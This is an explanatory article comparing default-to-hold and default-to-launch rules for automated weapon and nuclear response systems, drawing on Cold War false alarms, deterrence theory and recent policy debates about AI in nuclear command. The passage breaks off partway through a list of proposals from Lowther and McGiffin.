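# Default-to-launch and default-to-hold: what an automated military response does when the human says nothing

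## How an override default works

An override default is the rule that determines what an automated weapon system does when its human supervisor gives it no instruction. Radars, satellites and software do much of the work of detecting an attack and preparing a response, but in many such systems a person can order or stop the response. That person may be dead, asleep, confused or undecided, or may be trying to give an instruction over a communication link that has failed. Designers have to decide in advance what the system does in these cases.

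A default-to-hold system responds only if a human orders it to, while a default-to-launch system responds unless a human stops it. Some designers combine the two in a conditional default, which holds until certain conditions are met and then either switches to launch or passes authority to someone else. The choice arises for weapons as different as a ship's defensive missiles and a national nuclear arsenal.

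### One response, step by step

Picture an air-defence battery guarding an airfield. A single response runs through five steps:

1. Detection. A radar picks up an object that was not there a moment ago.
2. Classification. Software compares the object's speed, height and path with stored patterns and labels it: ballistic missile, hostile aircraft, friend, unknown.
3. Proposal. The software pairs the object with a launcher and puts the suggested engagement on the operator's screen.
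4. Window for human input. For some number of seconds the operator can approve the engagement, refuse it, or do neither.
5. Action. An interceptor leaves the launcher, or it does not.

None of this requires recent technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, traces the proposal step back to the Missile Minder, a 1970s command system. Its software recommended which unit should fire at which threat, and operators could also let it generate the commands itself. The report treats air defence as a closed loop, much like a factory control room. A display shows the state of the world, a person reads it, decides and moves a control, and the display then shows how the world has changed as a result.

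Nuclear retaliation follows the same steps with different components. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) lists the components of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network through which leaders decide on and order nuclear use. Early-warning satellites and radars detect a launch. Command systems gather the data for political leaders and commanders and transmit their instructions. Crews on land, in the air and under the sea receive those instructions and check that they are genuine. The "operator" is a head of government or someone acting with that authority, and several more people must handle an order before a weapon is launched. Someone may fail to respond at several points, and each point needs a default.

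The window at the fourth step is usually whatever time the other steps leave. Suppose a battery has T seconds between first radar contact and the last moment an interceptor could hit the object. If detection, classification and proposal take d seconds, and the interceptor needs f seconds to reach the object, the operator has at most T − d − f seconds. With invented figures of 120, 20 and 40 seconds, that is one minute. A faster missile shortens T but not d or f, so the operator's time shrinks by the full reduction in T. In a default-to-launch design, this is the veto window, the time between the system's announcement of a response and the moment after which nobody can stop it.

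The operator sees an early mistake in the same form as any other proposal. If the software labels a flock of birds a missile, the screen shows a missile. Under default-to-hold, this false alarm does harm only if a person approves it, whereas under default-to-launch it does harm unless a person catches it.

### Where the designs part

The difference is clearest in a ten-level scale of automation that the engineer Thomas Sheridan published in 1992 and that Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of actions, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it allows the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether and when it informs the operator.

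Default-to-hold is level 5 on the scale and default-to-launch is level 6. The sensors, screen, operator and even the buttons may be identical at both levels, but if the operator presses nothing, a level 5 system holds and a level 6 system launches.

| The operator... | Default-to-hold | Default-to-launch | Conditional default |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves in time | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| refuses in time | Holds | Holds | Holds |
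| is reachable but silent | Holds | Fires when the window closes | Holds, unless the set conditions come about |
| is unreachable (dead, or the link is down) | Holds | Fires when the window closes | Holds until the set conditions come about, then fires or passes the decision to someone else |

A default determines what an automated response system does when it receives no answer from its operator, either because the operator did not give one or because it did not get through. When an answer does arrive, default-to-launch and default-to-hold systems both launch if the operator approves and hold if the operator refuses. Designers choose the default long before anyone knows whether a particular attack is real. If the operator is silent, a default-to-hold system leaves a real attack unanswered but does no harm in a false alarm, while a default-to-launch system launches in both cases.

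Operator silence, as a technical term, means the absence of any valid human input, whatever the cause. Equipment at the launcher often registers only whether a valid signal arrived, so a commander's refusal over a dead line has the same effect as the commander's death. A lost refusal results in a launch under default-to-launch, and a lost approval results in a hold under default-to-hold. The equipment also doesn't register why an operator pressed neither button. An operator who cannot bring himself to approve a launch may do nothing, which counts as refusal under default-to-hold but as consent under default-to-launch.

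A conditional default is meant to improve on this by having the system gather evidence about the cause of the silence, such as whether the links to the leadership have gone dead and whether nuclear explosions have occurred. The best-known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, built in case the leadership was killed. Such a design can be no more reliable than its evidence, so it moves part of the problem from the fourth step back to detection and classification.

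Military engineers already class a missing operator as a kind of failure. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's main policy on the subject, defines "failure" to include human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, jamming and degraded communications, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. It adds that minimizing failure does not mean never engaging targets. The policy does require a hold in one case. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended must break off or get further input from an operator. This rule does not specify what should happen when an operator ignores a prompt.

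### Loops, consent and positive control

Most public discussion uses a different vocabulary, based on a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop has to act before the weapon can. A human on the loop watches the weapon work and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone switches it on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous weapons have one on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have none.

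"In the loop" roughly corresponds to default-to-hold and "on the loop" to default-to-launch, but the Pentagon defines its categories by who selects the target, not by what happens when the operator says nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritize targets automatically, and even time the shot, as long as an operator has chosen the target or the specific group of targets. So a heavily automated weapon can still hold until told otherwise. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a chosen target without further instruction. Such a missile stays on its rail if the operator never chooses a target, but once the operator has chosen one, saying nothing does not stop it. A weapon's default can therefore differ from one decision to the next.

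Writers also disagree about the terms. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, describe a human on the loop as controlling only the planning of the automation, which is much less than being able to halt an engagement in progress. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticises the interchangeable use of such terms and discusses the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, since it can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on each engagement. If so, the drone is capable of default-to-launch, but its system design and standard procedure make it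 default-to-hold. A buyer could not tell its default from a list of its capabilities, and a change of procedure might be enough to reverse it.

The official definitions may change soon. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy and ordered yearly reviews after that.

The older terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" fit the two defaults better. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under management by exception, it goes ahead and the person steps in only when something looks wrong. Cowen and Williams recommend consent because a person who has to agree to each step stays engaged and is less prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine reports without enough checking. They make an exception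 when almost no time is left, so their recommendation is close to a conditional default that depends on the time remaining.

Positive control means that a weapon fires only on a valid order that someone has given and the receiver has authenticated. The absence of an objection does not count as an order. This is the nuclear counterpart of management by consent. Some writers on nuclear command instead use "positive control" to mean the assurance that weapons will work when ordered, and call the prevention of unauthorized use "negative control".

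### What silence means on a train

The most familiar device that responds to a missing operator is the dead-man switch on a train. The driver keeps a handle or pedal pressed. If the driver faints and lets go, the power cuts out and the emergency brakes come on. Lawn mowers and treadmills work on the same principle. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault leaves the machine in the state they have judged harmless, which for a train is standing still.

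A dead-man switch can also be built to cause harm when the operator is lost, as in a bomb whose trigger arms when the hand comes off it. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers in the Cold War, developed such a device, called the Special Weapons Emergency Separation System. Once armed, it would detonate the nuclear weapons on board if the aircraft fell below a set altitude, typically because somebody had shot it down. Designs like this are called fail-deadly. In nuclear strategy, the term describes a force built to retaliate even after it loses its command, and a "dead-man design" is one meant to act after the human's death. That phrase is easy to misread, because a dead-man switch on a train does the opposite and stops the train when the driver lets go.

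Trains also show how hard it is to detect that a person can no longer respond. In 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a driver died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. The switch measured only pressure, so it could not detect his death. Many railways have since added vigilance devices, which sound a tone at intervals and apply the brakes unless the driver responds. The bomber's device had a similar limitation because it measured altitude as a stand-in for defeat. Any retaliation system meant to act on the death of its commanders must likewise rely on a measurable stand-in for that death.

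The engineer's rule is to fail toward the harmless state. For a train, that state is clear, because stopping only delays the passengers. In a nuclear crisis, people disagree about whether a force that does not launch after its commanders die is safe, so the rule does not by itself determine the default.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners faced this problem well before anyone drew up scales of automation. The political scientist Peter Feaver named it the always/never dilemma, and Scott Sagan used the phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of nuclear weapons accidents. In a passage reproduced in the blogger Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that political leaders asked US military commanders "to do the impossible". The leaders demanded that the military always be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice,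 on any day of the year, even after absorbing a catastrophic nuclear attack. They demanded just as strongly that there never be a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use.

Deterrence, the effort to prevent an attack by threatening punishment, requires weapons that work when needed and only then. Lindsay points out that an enemy has little to fear from weapons that may fail, and little reason to behave if they may go off whatever it does. But measures that serve one requirement tend to undermine the other. Weapons kept ready for instant or automatic launch are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons that have many safeguards and are disconnected from the command network are more likely to be destroyed or disabled in a crisis before anyone can use them.

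Default-to-hold gives priority to the "never", because the system launches nothing if the operator doesn't respond, whatever the reason, while default-to-launch gives priority to the "always", because the response goes ahead anyway. A state does not have to rely on the default alone. Lindsay describes the usual remedies as redundant communications, multiple contingency plans and drilled procedures. Extra communication links make it less likely that the operator will be unreachable, but they cannot rule it out, so the default still determines what happens when everything else has failed.

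The dilemma does not require automation, either. Lindsay illustrates it with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a doomsday device that goes off by itself if they are attacked, while the Americans give a deranged officer enough authority to start a war without permission. In his reading, both sides have pushed the "always" side of the dilemma too far.

### Two kinds of launch

"Launch" in "default-to-launch" means releasing any weapon in response to an attack, whether a nuclear missile aimed at another country or an interceptor aimed at a missile. Both go through the five steps and need a default, but arguments that suit one may fail badly for the other.

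Missile defence and retaliation have different deadlines. An interceptor is useless once the incoming missile has landed, so deciding too late has the same effect as deciding to hold. States disperse their weapons across submarines, aircraft and land bases so that part of the force will survive an attack. If it does, and somebody is left to give the order, retaliation can come hours or days later. The exception is launch on warning, in which a state fires based on sensor reports before the attacking weapons arrive. A leader who adopts that policy gives up the extra time and faces a deadline much closer to the air-defence operator's.

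The consequences of a mistaken launch differ even more. Firing an interceptor at a false target may waste only the interceptor, but it may also kill friendly aircrew. Hawley and colleagues report an unacceptable number of friendly-fire engagements by the Patriot air-defence system in the Gulf wars. Those errors are serious, but a military can investigate them and change its software. A nuclear missile launched because of a false alarm could kill a great many people within half an hour and provoke nuclear retaliation.

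Officials and lawmakers already treat defensive fire differently from other uses of autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. It waives that review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than people could handle one at a time. The waiver covers only fire at materiel, not people. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill that three members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous weapons. It would exempt missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Even outside that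 exemption, the bill may allow either default, because "approval" implies that the weapon holds fire until a person agrees, while "oversight" could mean only that a person has a chance to object.

There are three broad views on which default to choose. Some people argue for default-to-hold because they think no response should happen without a positive human command, whatever the reason for the silence. Others argue for default-to-launch where an attacker could otherwise prevent the response by killing or isolating the operator, or where there is too little time to ask for permission. A third group prefers a conditional default, which holds in peacetime and changes only under conditions set in advance. A person can consistently take one view about interceptors and another about nuclear missiles.

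## The case for holding fire unless a human orders it

Supporters of default-to-hold point out that nuclear warning systems have several times reported missile attacks that were not happening, while no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Nobody can call back a missile launched on a false report. If the report is true, whoever survives can still order retaliation with weapons the attack did not reach. So they argue that an automated system should hold fire when no command arrives.

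Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer, gives the fullest recent statement of this view in *Loose cannons*. He describes a night in 1973 when he and a crewmate sat strapped into their chairs in an underground launch centre in Montana, waiting for an order to fire the 50 Minuteman missiles under their control, but the order never came. Blair later studied nuclear command at Princeton and co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons.

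Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argue in the War on the Rocks article "Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability" that the United States should renounce "dead hand" systems, the popular name for dead-man designs in nuclear forces. They want it to strengthen its second strike instead, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist Nathan Orlando makes a more philosophical case in "Salvific User Error", a 2026 article in the journal *Survival* that the Russian outlet RTVI quotes at length. He argues that human doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that a machine has none of them.

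These writers accept some automation. Scharre and Depp think AI could improve early warning. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, goes further. He wants AI throughout nuclear command and control but would leave the decision to launch to the president.

Blair's position is also stricter than default-to-hold alone. He wants to abolish launch on warning even though it already meets the definition, since no American missile leaves its silo until the president gives an order. In his timeline of a Russian attack, officers have about a minute to brief the president, who then has roughly six minutes to choose a response. He thinks this pace turns people into "virtual automatons", and that a positive command is worth having only if the person who gives it has had time to think. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance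 of Terror*, an editorial for the Arms Control Association, likewise calls human control necessary but insufficient, and urges nuclear states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation.

### How a positive-command system works

In the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command developed an early default-to-hold procedure for its bombers. Its commanders feared that a surprise attack would destroy the aircraft on the ground, so they wanted to send them up at the first warning, before anyone could know whether the warning was true. Under the procedure, first called "fail safe" and later "positive control", a bomber flew toward its target only as far as a set point outside Soviet territory. To go further, the crew needed a coded "go" order. A crew that received no order flew home, whether because its radio had failed, its commanders had been killed or leaders in Washington had changed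 their minds.

The procedure let commanders send up bombers on a doubtful alarm and lose only some fuel if it was false. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so silence had to stop an attack before the launch, and the safeguards were concentrated on the launch order.

Blair sets out the American sequence:

1. The president tells the Pentagon war room which response to carry out, and officers there challenge the president to prove his identity with a set of codes.
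2. The war room writes the launch order, which is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, authentication codes and unlock codes.
3. The order goes directly to submarines, bombers and missile crews.
4. Each crew checks the authentication codes against codes in its own possession. Missile crews keep theirs in a safe, along with the launch keys.
5. If the codes match, the crew unlocks the selected missiles and sends the launch signal.

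If anything fails to arrive at any of these steps, the missiles stay in their silos.

Two further safeguards are meant to stop people from acting without an order. The two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in every critical step. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn separate keys simultaneously, and the designers placed the switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The second safeguard is a coded lock on the weapon, called a permissive action link. The United States began fitting these locks to nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, partly because allied troops were handling some of them. A soldier who has the weapon but not the code cannot detonate it, so a crew cut off from headquarters lacks both permission to use the weapon and the ability to detonate it.

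These safeguards establish that an order has the right form, but not that the right person gave it. According to Blair, the military, not the president, has always held the launch authorization codes, and copies of the codes needed for a valid order were spread widely through the forces. A launch officer like him could not have told a presidential order from an unauthorized one that carried correct codes. He also knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command, which now runs US nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. A default-to-hold design prevents a launch when no order comes, but only the safeguards built around it protect against a false or foolish order. Some people want to add more of them. Kimball proposes talks among nuclear states on automated "firebreaks", software barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

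### Four false alarms

The rest of the argument depends on false alarms being a real and recurring problem. Four cases are especially well known, and each raises the question of what a default-to-launch system would have done with the same data.

On October 5, 1960, a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, of an approaching Soviet missile attack. The computer put the certainty at 99.9 percent. The warning was false: the new radar's signals had bounced off the moon as it rose over Norway. Orlando, in the passage that RTVI quotes, writes that the station corrected its report before NORAD had told the president. A default-to-launch system connected only to that radar would have begun its countdown, because 99.9 percent would meet almost any threshold a designer might set. It would then have fired unless the staff recognized the moon and vetoed the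 launch in time.

At about 3 a.m. on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD in Colorado showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States (UPI, 2019). A technician had put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into an operational NORAD computer, and the warning network then passed the simulated data to other command posts. Missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

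According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were calm, and the radar sites reported no missiles. Another account from the Union of Concerned Scientists says the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data also showed no attack. Blair writes that warning crews took eight minutes in each of "the two scariest episodes", which he does not date. The procedure allowed them three minutes, and he reports that they were fired on the spot for taking longer.

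A default-to-launch system that took its data from NORAD's computers would have registered a full-scale attack and fired unless somebody stopped it within a few minutes. If engineers had instead connected it directly to the radars and satellites, it would have registered no attack.

On June 3, 1980, displays in Colorado showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. The erratic numbers made operators suspicious, although bomber crews had already begun to man their aircraft. Different command centres received different readings at different times, according to a declassified military briefing held by the National Security Archive at George Washington University. The briefing traces the fault to a bad computer chip in the equipment that transmitted the data. The false warning recurred on June 6, and some bomber crews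 started their engines, according to a White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The briefing logs one conference of duty officers that opened at 19:51 and closed two minutes later, while spurious readings continued to appear.

A crude trigger set to fire at, say, 100 missiles would have started a countdown when the display showed 200. A better-designed one might have rejected a count this erratic. The commands made a similar change afterwards, so that Strategic Air Command would not raise its alert until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or data came in directly from the sensors.

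On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American Minuteman missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false because he thought five missiles were far too few for a first strike and ground radars had not picked them up. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that he also knew the warning system was new and little tested. The reported missiles were about 20 minutes away, so waiting that long would also have shown that the alarm was false.

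Accounts differ over what Petrov did next. Scharre and Depp say he reported a malfunction, while Orlando says he did nothing. Chatham House adds that he later received an official reprimand for departing from protocol. A default-to-launch system connected to those satellites would have fired unless its designers had set a minimum above five missiles or somebody had vetoed the launch. A report of a malfunction might have served as a veto, but inaction would have counted as consent. If Petrov did nothing, his inaction prevented a launch only because the people above him needed a report before they could act.

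Orlando also writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed the warning on. That is a guess, because they never had to decide, and they too could have asked why the radars showed nothing. The case shows that a warning system can be badly wrong during a period of high tension, but it is weaker evidence that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war.

### How much the alarms prove

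Supporters of default-to-hold have to concede that none of the four alarms would have set off a system that waited for confirmed nuclear explosions, because nothing exploded. The alarms are strong evidence against firing on sensor warnings without anyone's agreement, but rather weak evidence against a dead-man design that first requires proof of detonations on the country's own soil. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's study for the research organisation RAND, does treat a false indication of attack in Russia's dead-hand system as a separate route to accidental nuclear war. That risk has to be supported with other evidence, since the famous false alarms don't provide any.

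People caught these errors through checks that a machine could also make, as well as through intuition. In 1979 the radars and satellites contradicted the computers, and in 1980 the numbers were absurd. The United States already requires dual phenomenology, which is confirmation of an attack by two independent kinds of sensor. Scharre and Depp ask whether any AI used in nuclear operations should face an equivalent test, with two separately trained systems.

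Requiring both satellites and radar to confirm an attack guards against a fault in either one, but Barrett shows that it doesn't prevent every false alarm. The faulty chip that caused false warnings in 1980 was in the equipment that carried data from the sensors. Some real events, such as the launch of an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, might also look like a nuclear attack to both kinds of sensor. In 1995 a Norwegian rocket looked enough like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar to alarm Russia's leaders.

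The defenders' best reply is that nobody had thought to write a rule about the moon, or about a training tape in the wrong machine. Orlando argues that AI systems cope badly with unfamiliar situations, whereas a person can notice that something is odd without a rule for it. Schwartz and Horowitz, who see a use for automated threats and explain in War on the Rocks why they can be so credible, concede that several Cold War alarms could have led to mistaken retaliation if a human had not found the error.

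Suppose false warnings serious enough to demand a decision occur F times a year and real attacks occur A times a year. Suppose also that operators are silent in a share s of the false warnings and a share t of the real attacks. Switching the default from hold to launch then adds F × s wrongful launches a year, but also A × t retaliations that would not otherwise have happened on time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious false warning occurs every 10 years and a real attack every 1,000 years. Suppose also that operators are silent in 5 percent of the false warnings and 50 percent of the attacks, since an attacker will try to silence them. A system that launches when operators are silent would then produce one wrongful launch every 200 years and one additional retaliation every 2,000 years, or ten wrongful launches for each retaliation it adds.

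The ratio depends on A, which nobody can measure. Advocates of default-to-launch will add that A depends on the default itself, since an enemy who expects certain retaliation may never attack. F can also change, and Barrett explains why it should rise in a crisis. In calm times, operators can investigate a minor anomaly until they have explained it. In a crisis, with a launch decision due in minutes, an anomaly still unexplained by the deadline has the same effect as a serious alarm. Leaders who already expect an attack are also more likely to believe one has begun. False alarms are therefore most dangerous when a government would be most tempted to switch its default to launch.

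### What nobody can take back

False alarms matter mainly because a mistaken launch cannot be corrected. In 1980, after the bad chip had sent bomber crews running to their planes, Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted in a letter to President Jimmy Carter that the automated parts of the warning system would produce misleading indications from time to time. But in a passage quoted by Time magazine, he assured Carter that there was no chance of "irretrievable actions" based on ambiguous computer information.

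Brown's assurance depended on which steps the system allowed before a human decision. Crews started engines, boarded aircraft and got a command plane into the air, and then they stopped. An alarm could trigger many steps with little harm because every step before the launch order could be reversed. In a default-to-launch design, human silence leads to the launch itself, the only step that can't be reversed.

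Because a launch cannot be undone, holding fire also has the advantage of leaving the decision open. A government that holds fire at noon can still launch an hour or a week later, with better information. If the warning turns out to be false, the government has lost nothing by waiting, whereas launching at noon would have started a nuclear war.

Blair argues that a delayed decision is likely to be better even when the attack is real. Leaders could assess the damage first, choose targets in line with humanitarian law, and decide whether conventional weapons would be enough for some of them. To show the danger of haste, he describes an exercise in which Carter, angered by a limited Soviet strike, ordered a massive counterattack. According to a general who stood beside Carter, the order all but guaranteed that the Soviets would fire everything they had held back. Blair would use the minutes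 now reserved for the launch decision to evacuate the president, successors and senior advisers, so that someone is left to give an order later.

This advantage lasts only as long as someone can give the order. If the attack kills everyone with authority, permanently cuts communications or destroys the weapons, holding fire becomes irreversible too.

### What has to survive

The policy of waiting therefore depends on leaders, communications and weapons surviving an attack. Its supporters concede that communications are a serious weakness, and Blair concedes more than most. He reports that when he served, many insiders had lost confidence that the United States could retaliate at all. A few dozen well-aimed warheads could have crippled its command system. The best hope was Looking Glass, a fleet of command aircraft that always kept one plane over the American heartland. Its most reliable radios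 were short-range, and a vital antenna, a three-mile wire trailing behind the plane, tended to jam as it unwound. Analysts had also concluded that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions could leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes.

Engineers have since protected the command aircraft against such pulses. But in 2020 Blair still expected the network to collapse within minutes, or hours at most, after a first strike. Anti-satellite weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and cyberattacks were adding to the danger, and a single cause might cut several links at once. He wanted Washington to raise annual spending on nuclear command and warning from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more, so that the command system could last as long as the submarines it directs.

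The case for holding fire depends on a condition that Blair, its best-known American advocate, thought the United States did not meet. He argued that launching sooner would not fix this weakness, because launch on warning needs the same fragile network to work perfectly within minutes. This is a good argument against launch on warning, but a less complete one against a dead-man design, which is meant to work after the network is gone.

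The United States can plausibly wait because its ballistic missile submarines hide at sea and, in Blair's estimate, could endure for days, weeks or months after an attack. Even in his launch-on-warning timeline, the submarines begin firing some 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, several minutes after warheads start exploding on American soil. A president or successor who regained contact with them the following week could still order them to fire. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes that launch on warning leaves minutes for a decision, while other scenarios leave days or weeks.

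Other countries would have fewer weapons left after an attack. Britain and France have kept small arsenals, trusting that enough would survive to penetrate Moscow's defences. Gottemoeller (2021) warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* that this trust may not last, because sensors everywhere and large-scale data analysis could let an adversary find mobile missiles and even submarines. A country with very few submarines at sea could lose much of its ability to retaliate if an adversary found one. It can prepare orders to be carried out if its leaders die, but those orders are useless if the weapons have been destroyed.

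India and Pakistan are so close that missiles between them would arrive in much less than the half hour an intercontinental missile takes. Orlando notes that hypersonic weapons could reduce the time for a decision to as little as three minutes. A country whose weapons can survive an attack can still wait, but a short flight time makes it harder to get its leaders to safety, and without them there may be nobody to give the delayed order.

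Russia is the hardest case for holding fire by default, because the argument about survival has persuaded some of the people responsible there. Barrett cites Russian analysts who prefer launching on warning to retaliating afterwards, since their forces might not survive a disarming first strike. The ChinaTalk interview with McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, includes the claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues more generally that states that doubt their second strike are more likely to automate in dangerous ways. The countries with the weakest case for waiting may therefore also have the systems that most need a human check.

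Supporters have tried to apply the principle to defensive weapons. Scharre and Depp recall that during the 1980s Congress required "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. The argument about delay mostly fails for these weapons because interceptors must launch quickly. The remaining argument is that requiring a human order helps prevent harmful mistakes, but the record of such orders is mixed. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Humans were in the loop both times, but they did not fully understand the automation they were supervising.

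Orlando doubts that any ban on AI launch decisions could be guaranteed. He thinks the resulting suspicion would strengthen deterrence, since an attacker who fears retaliation without human hesitation is less likely to strike. He still opposes building such a system because he thinks it would not improve security and would expose everyone to a catastrophic risk.

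## The case for launching unless a human intervenes

A default-to-hold policy works only if someone is able and willing to order retaliation after an attack. Supporters of default-to-launch doubt that a country can count on either. An enemy may kill the president, or cut the links to the missile crews, before any order goes out. A president who survives may reason that firing back will not restore the destroyed cities and will probably bring a second salvo down on the survivors. An enemy who expects this has less to fear from attacking. If the response goes ahead unless someone stops it, the enemy gains nothing by killing the president and cannot count on a surviving president's hesitation to prevent retaliation.

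The argument is mostly about time for interceptors and mostly about deterrence for nuclear weapons. Supporters hope a nuclear system will never fire because every possible attacker will expect it to retaliate and so will not attack.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic in two books of the 1960s. He wanted to know how to make someone believe a threat that would be ruinous to carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives way, the other has little reason to believe it, since the jump would kill them both. But the first climber can edge toward the drop or take one foot off the rock. Either of them might then fall by accident, and the second climber may give in just to end the risk. Schelling called this "the threat that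 leaves something to chance".

He also used the game of chicken, in which two cars race toward each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Nuclear threats, like the climber's threat to jump, are hard to believe because carrying them out would be disastrous for whoever made them. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would really "trade New York for Paris". Governments can try to remove such doubts by giving officers authority to launch, keeping missiles on hair-trigger alert, or making threats so publicly that backing down would be humiliating. In all these cases a person still has to choose to launch. A computer programmed to launch does so without anyone having to decide that it is worth it. On this argument,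 using one is as close as a government can get to giving up its ability to back down.

Suppose an attacker would gain G from an attack that went unanswered and lose L if the victim retaliated. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below G ÷ (G + L). With invented values of 10 for G and 990 for L, that threshold is 1 percent. This supports Schelling's point that a risk of retaliation is enough to deter, so a machine could deter even an enemy who only half believes it would launch. But a president who probably would not retaliate could also deter, as long as the chance that he would is above the threshold. Supporters of default-to-launch therefore have to show that, without it, the chance of retaliation is dangerously low, or that an enemy thinks it is.

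In a game of Chicken, if both drivers throw away their steering wheels at once, neither can swerve. Two nuclear states with default-to-launch systems would be in the same position after a false alarm in either system, because the mistaken launch would be a real attack on the other country and would trigger its system too.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took the idea to its extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine reprinted an extract in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. Kahn imagined a computer linked to nuclear bombs that could destroy the earth. If anyone attacked the United States, the computer would set them off automatically, and nobody could stop it. Kahn used the machine to show where a common assumption led, and he was not proposing to build one. Many strategists in 1960 assumed that any nuclear war would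 be all-out, instant and unstoppable, which Kahn thought was nonsense.

Herman Kahn judged deterrents by six qualities, listed in a Hudson Institute paper: a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first two, because it threatens to end the world and is designed so that nobody can switch it off.

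Kahn still rejected it. He thought it was provocative and not controllable enough, and he considered both how likely deterrence was to succeed and what would happen if it failed. A failure, he wrote, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

That objection would apply even if the machine never misread a sensor. If an enemy attacked anyway, out of madness or miscalculation, the machine would extend the disaster from one country to the whole world. A designer can address the size of the response by making it smaller. The automation is harder to fix, because it makes the threat believable.

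### What Lowther and McGiffin would automate

The best-known American proposal is *America Needs a Dead Hand*, published in August 2019 by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy and command to US Air Force students. They argue that what they call attack-time compression may soon leave the president too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and get the order out. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but Lowther and McGiffin allow about 30 minutes for a land-based missile, 15 for one fired from a submarine and perhaps six for a hypersonic cruise missile. They also worry that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy key parts of the command network before the main attack arrives.

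They describe four ways to deal with this:

- build a force that can absorb a surprise attack and still respond, for example by putting missiles on road and rail launchers;
- strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent;
- place American missiles close to the adversary's borders, so that both sides are short of time and have a reason to negotiate;
- build a command system based on artificial intelligence.

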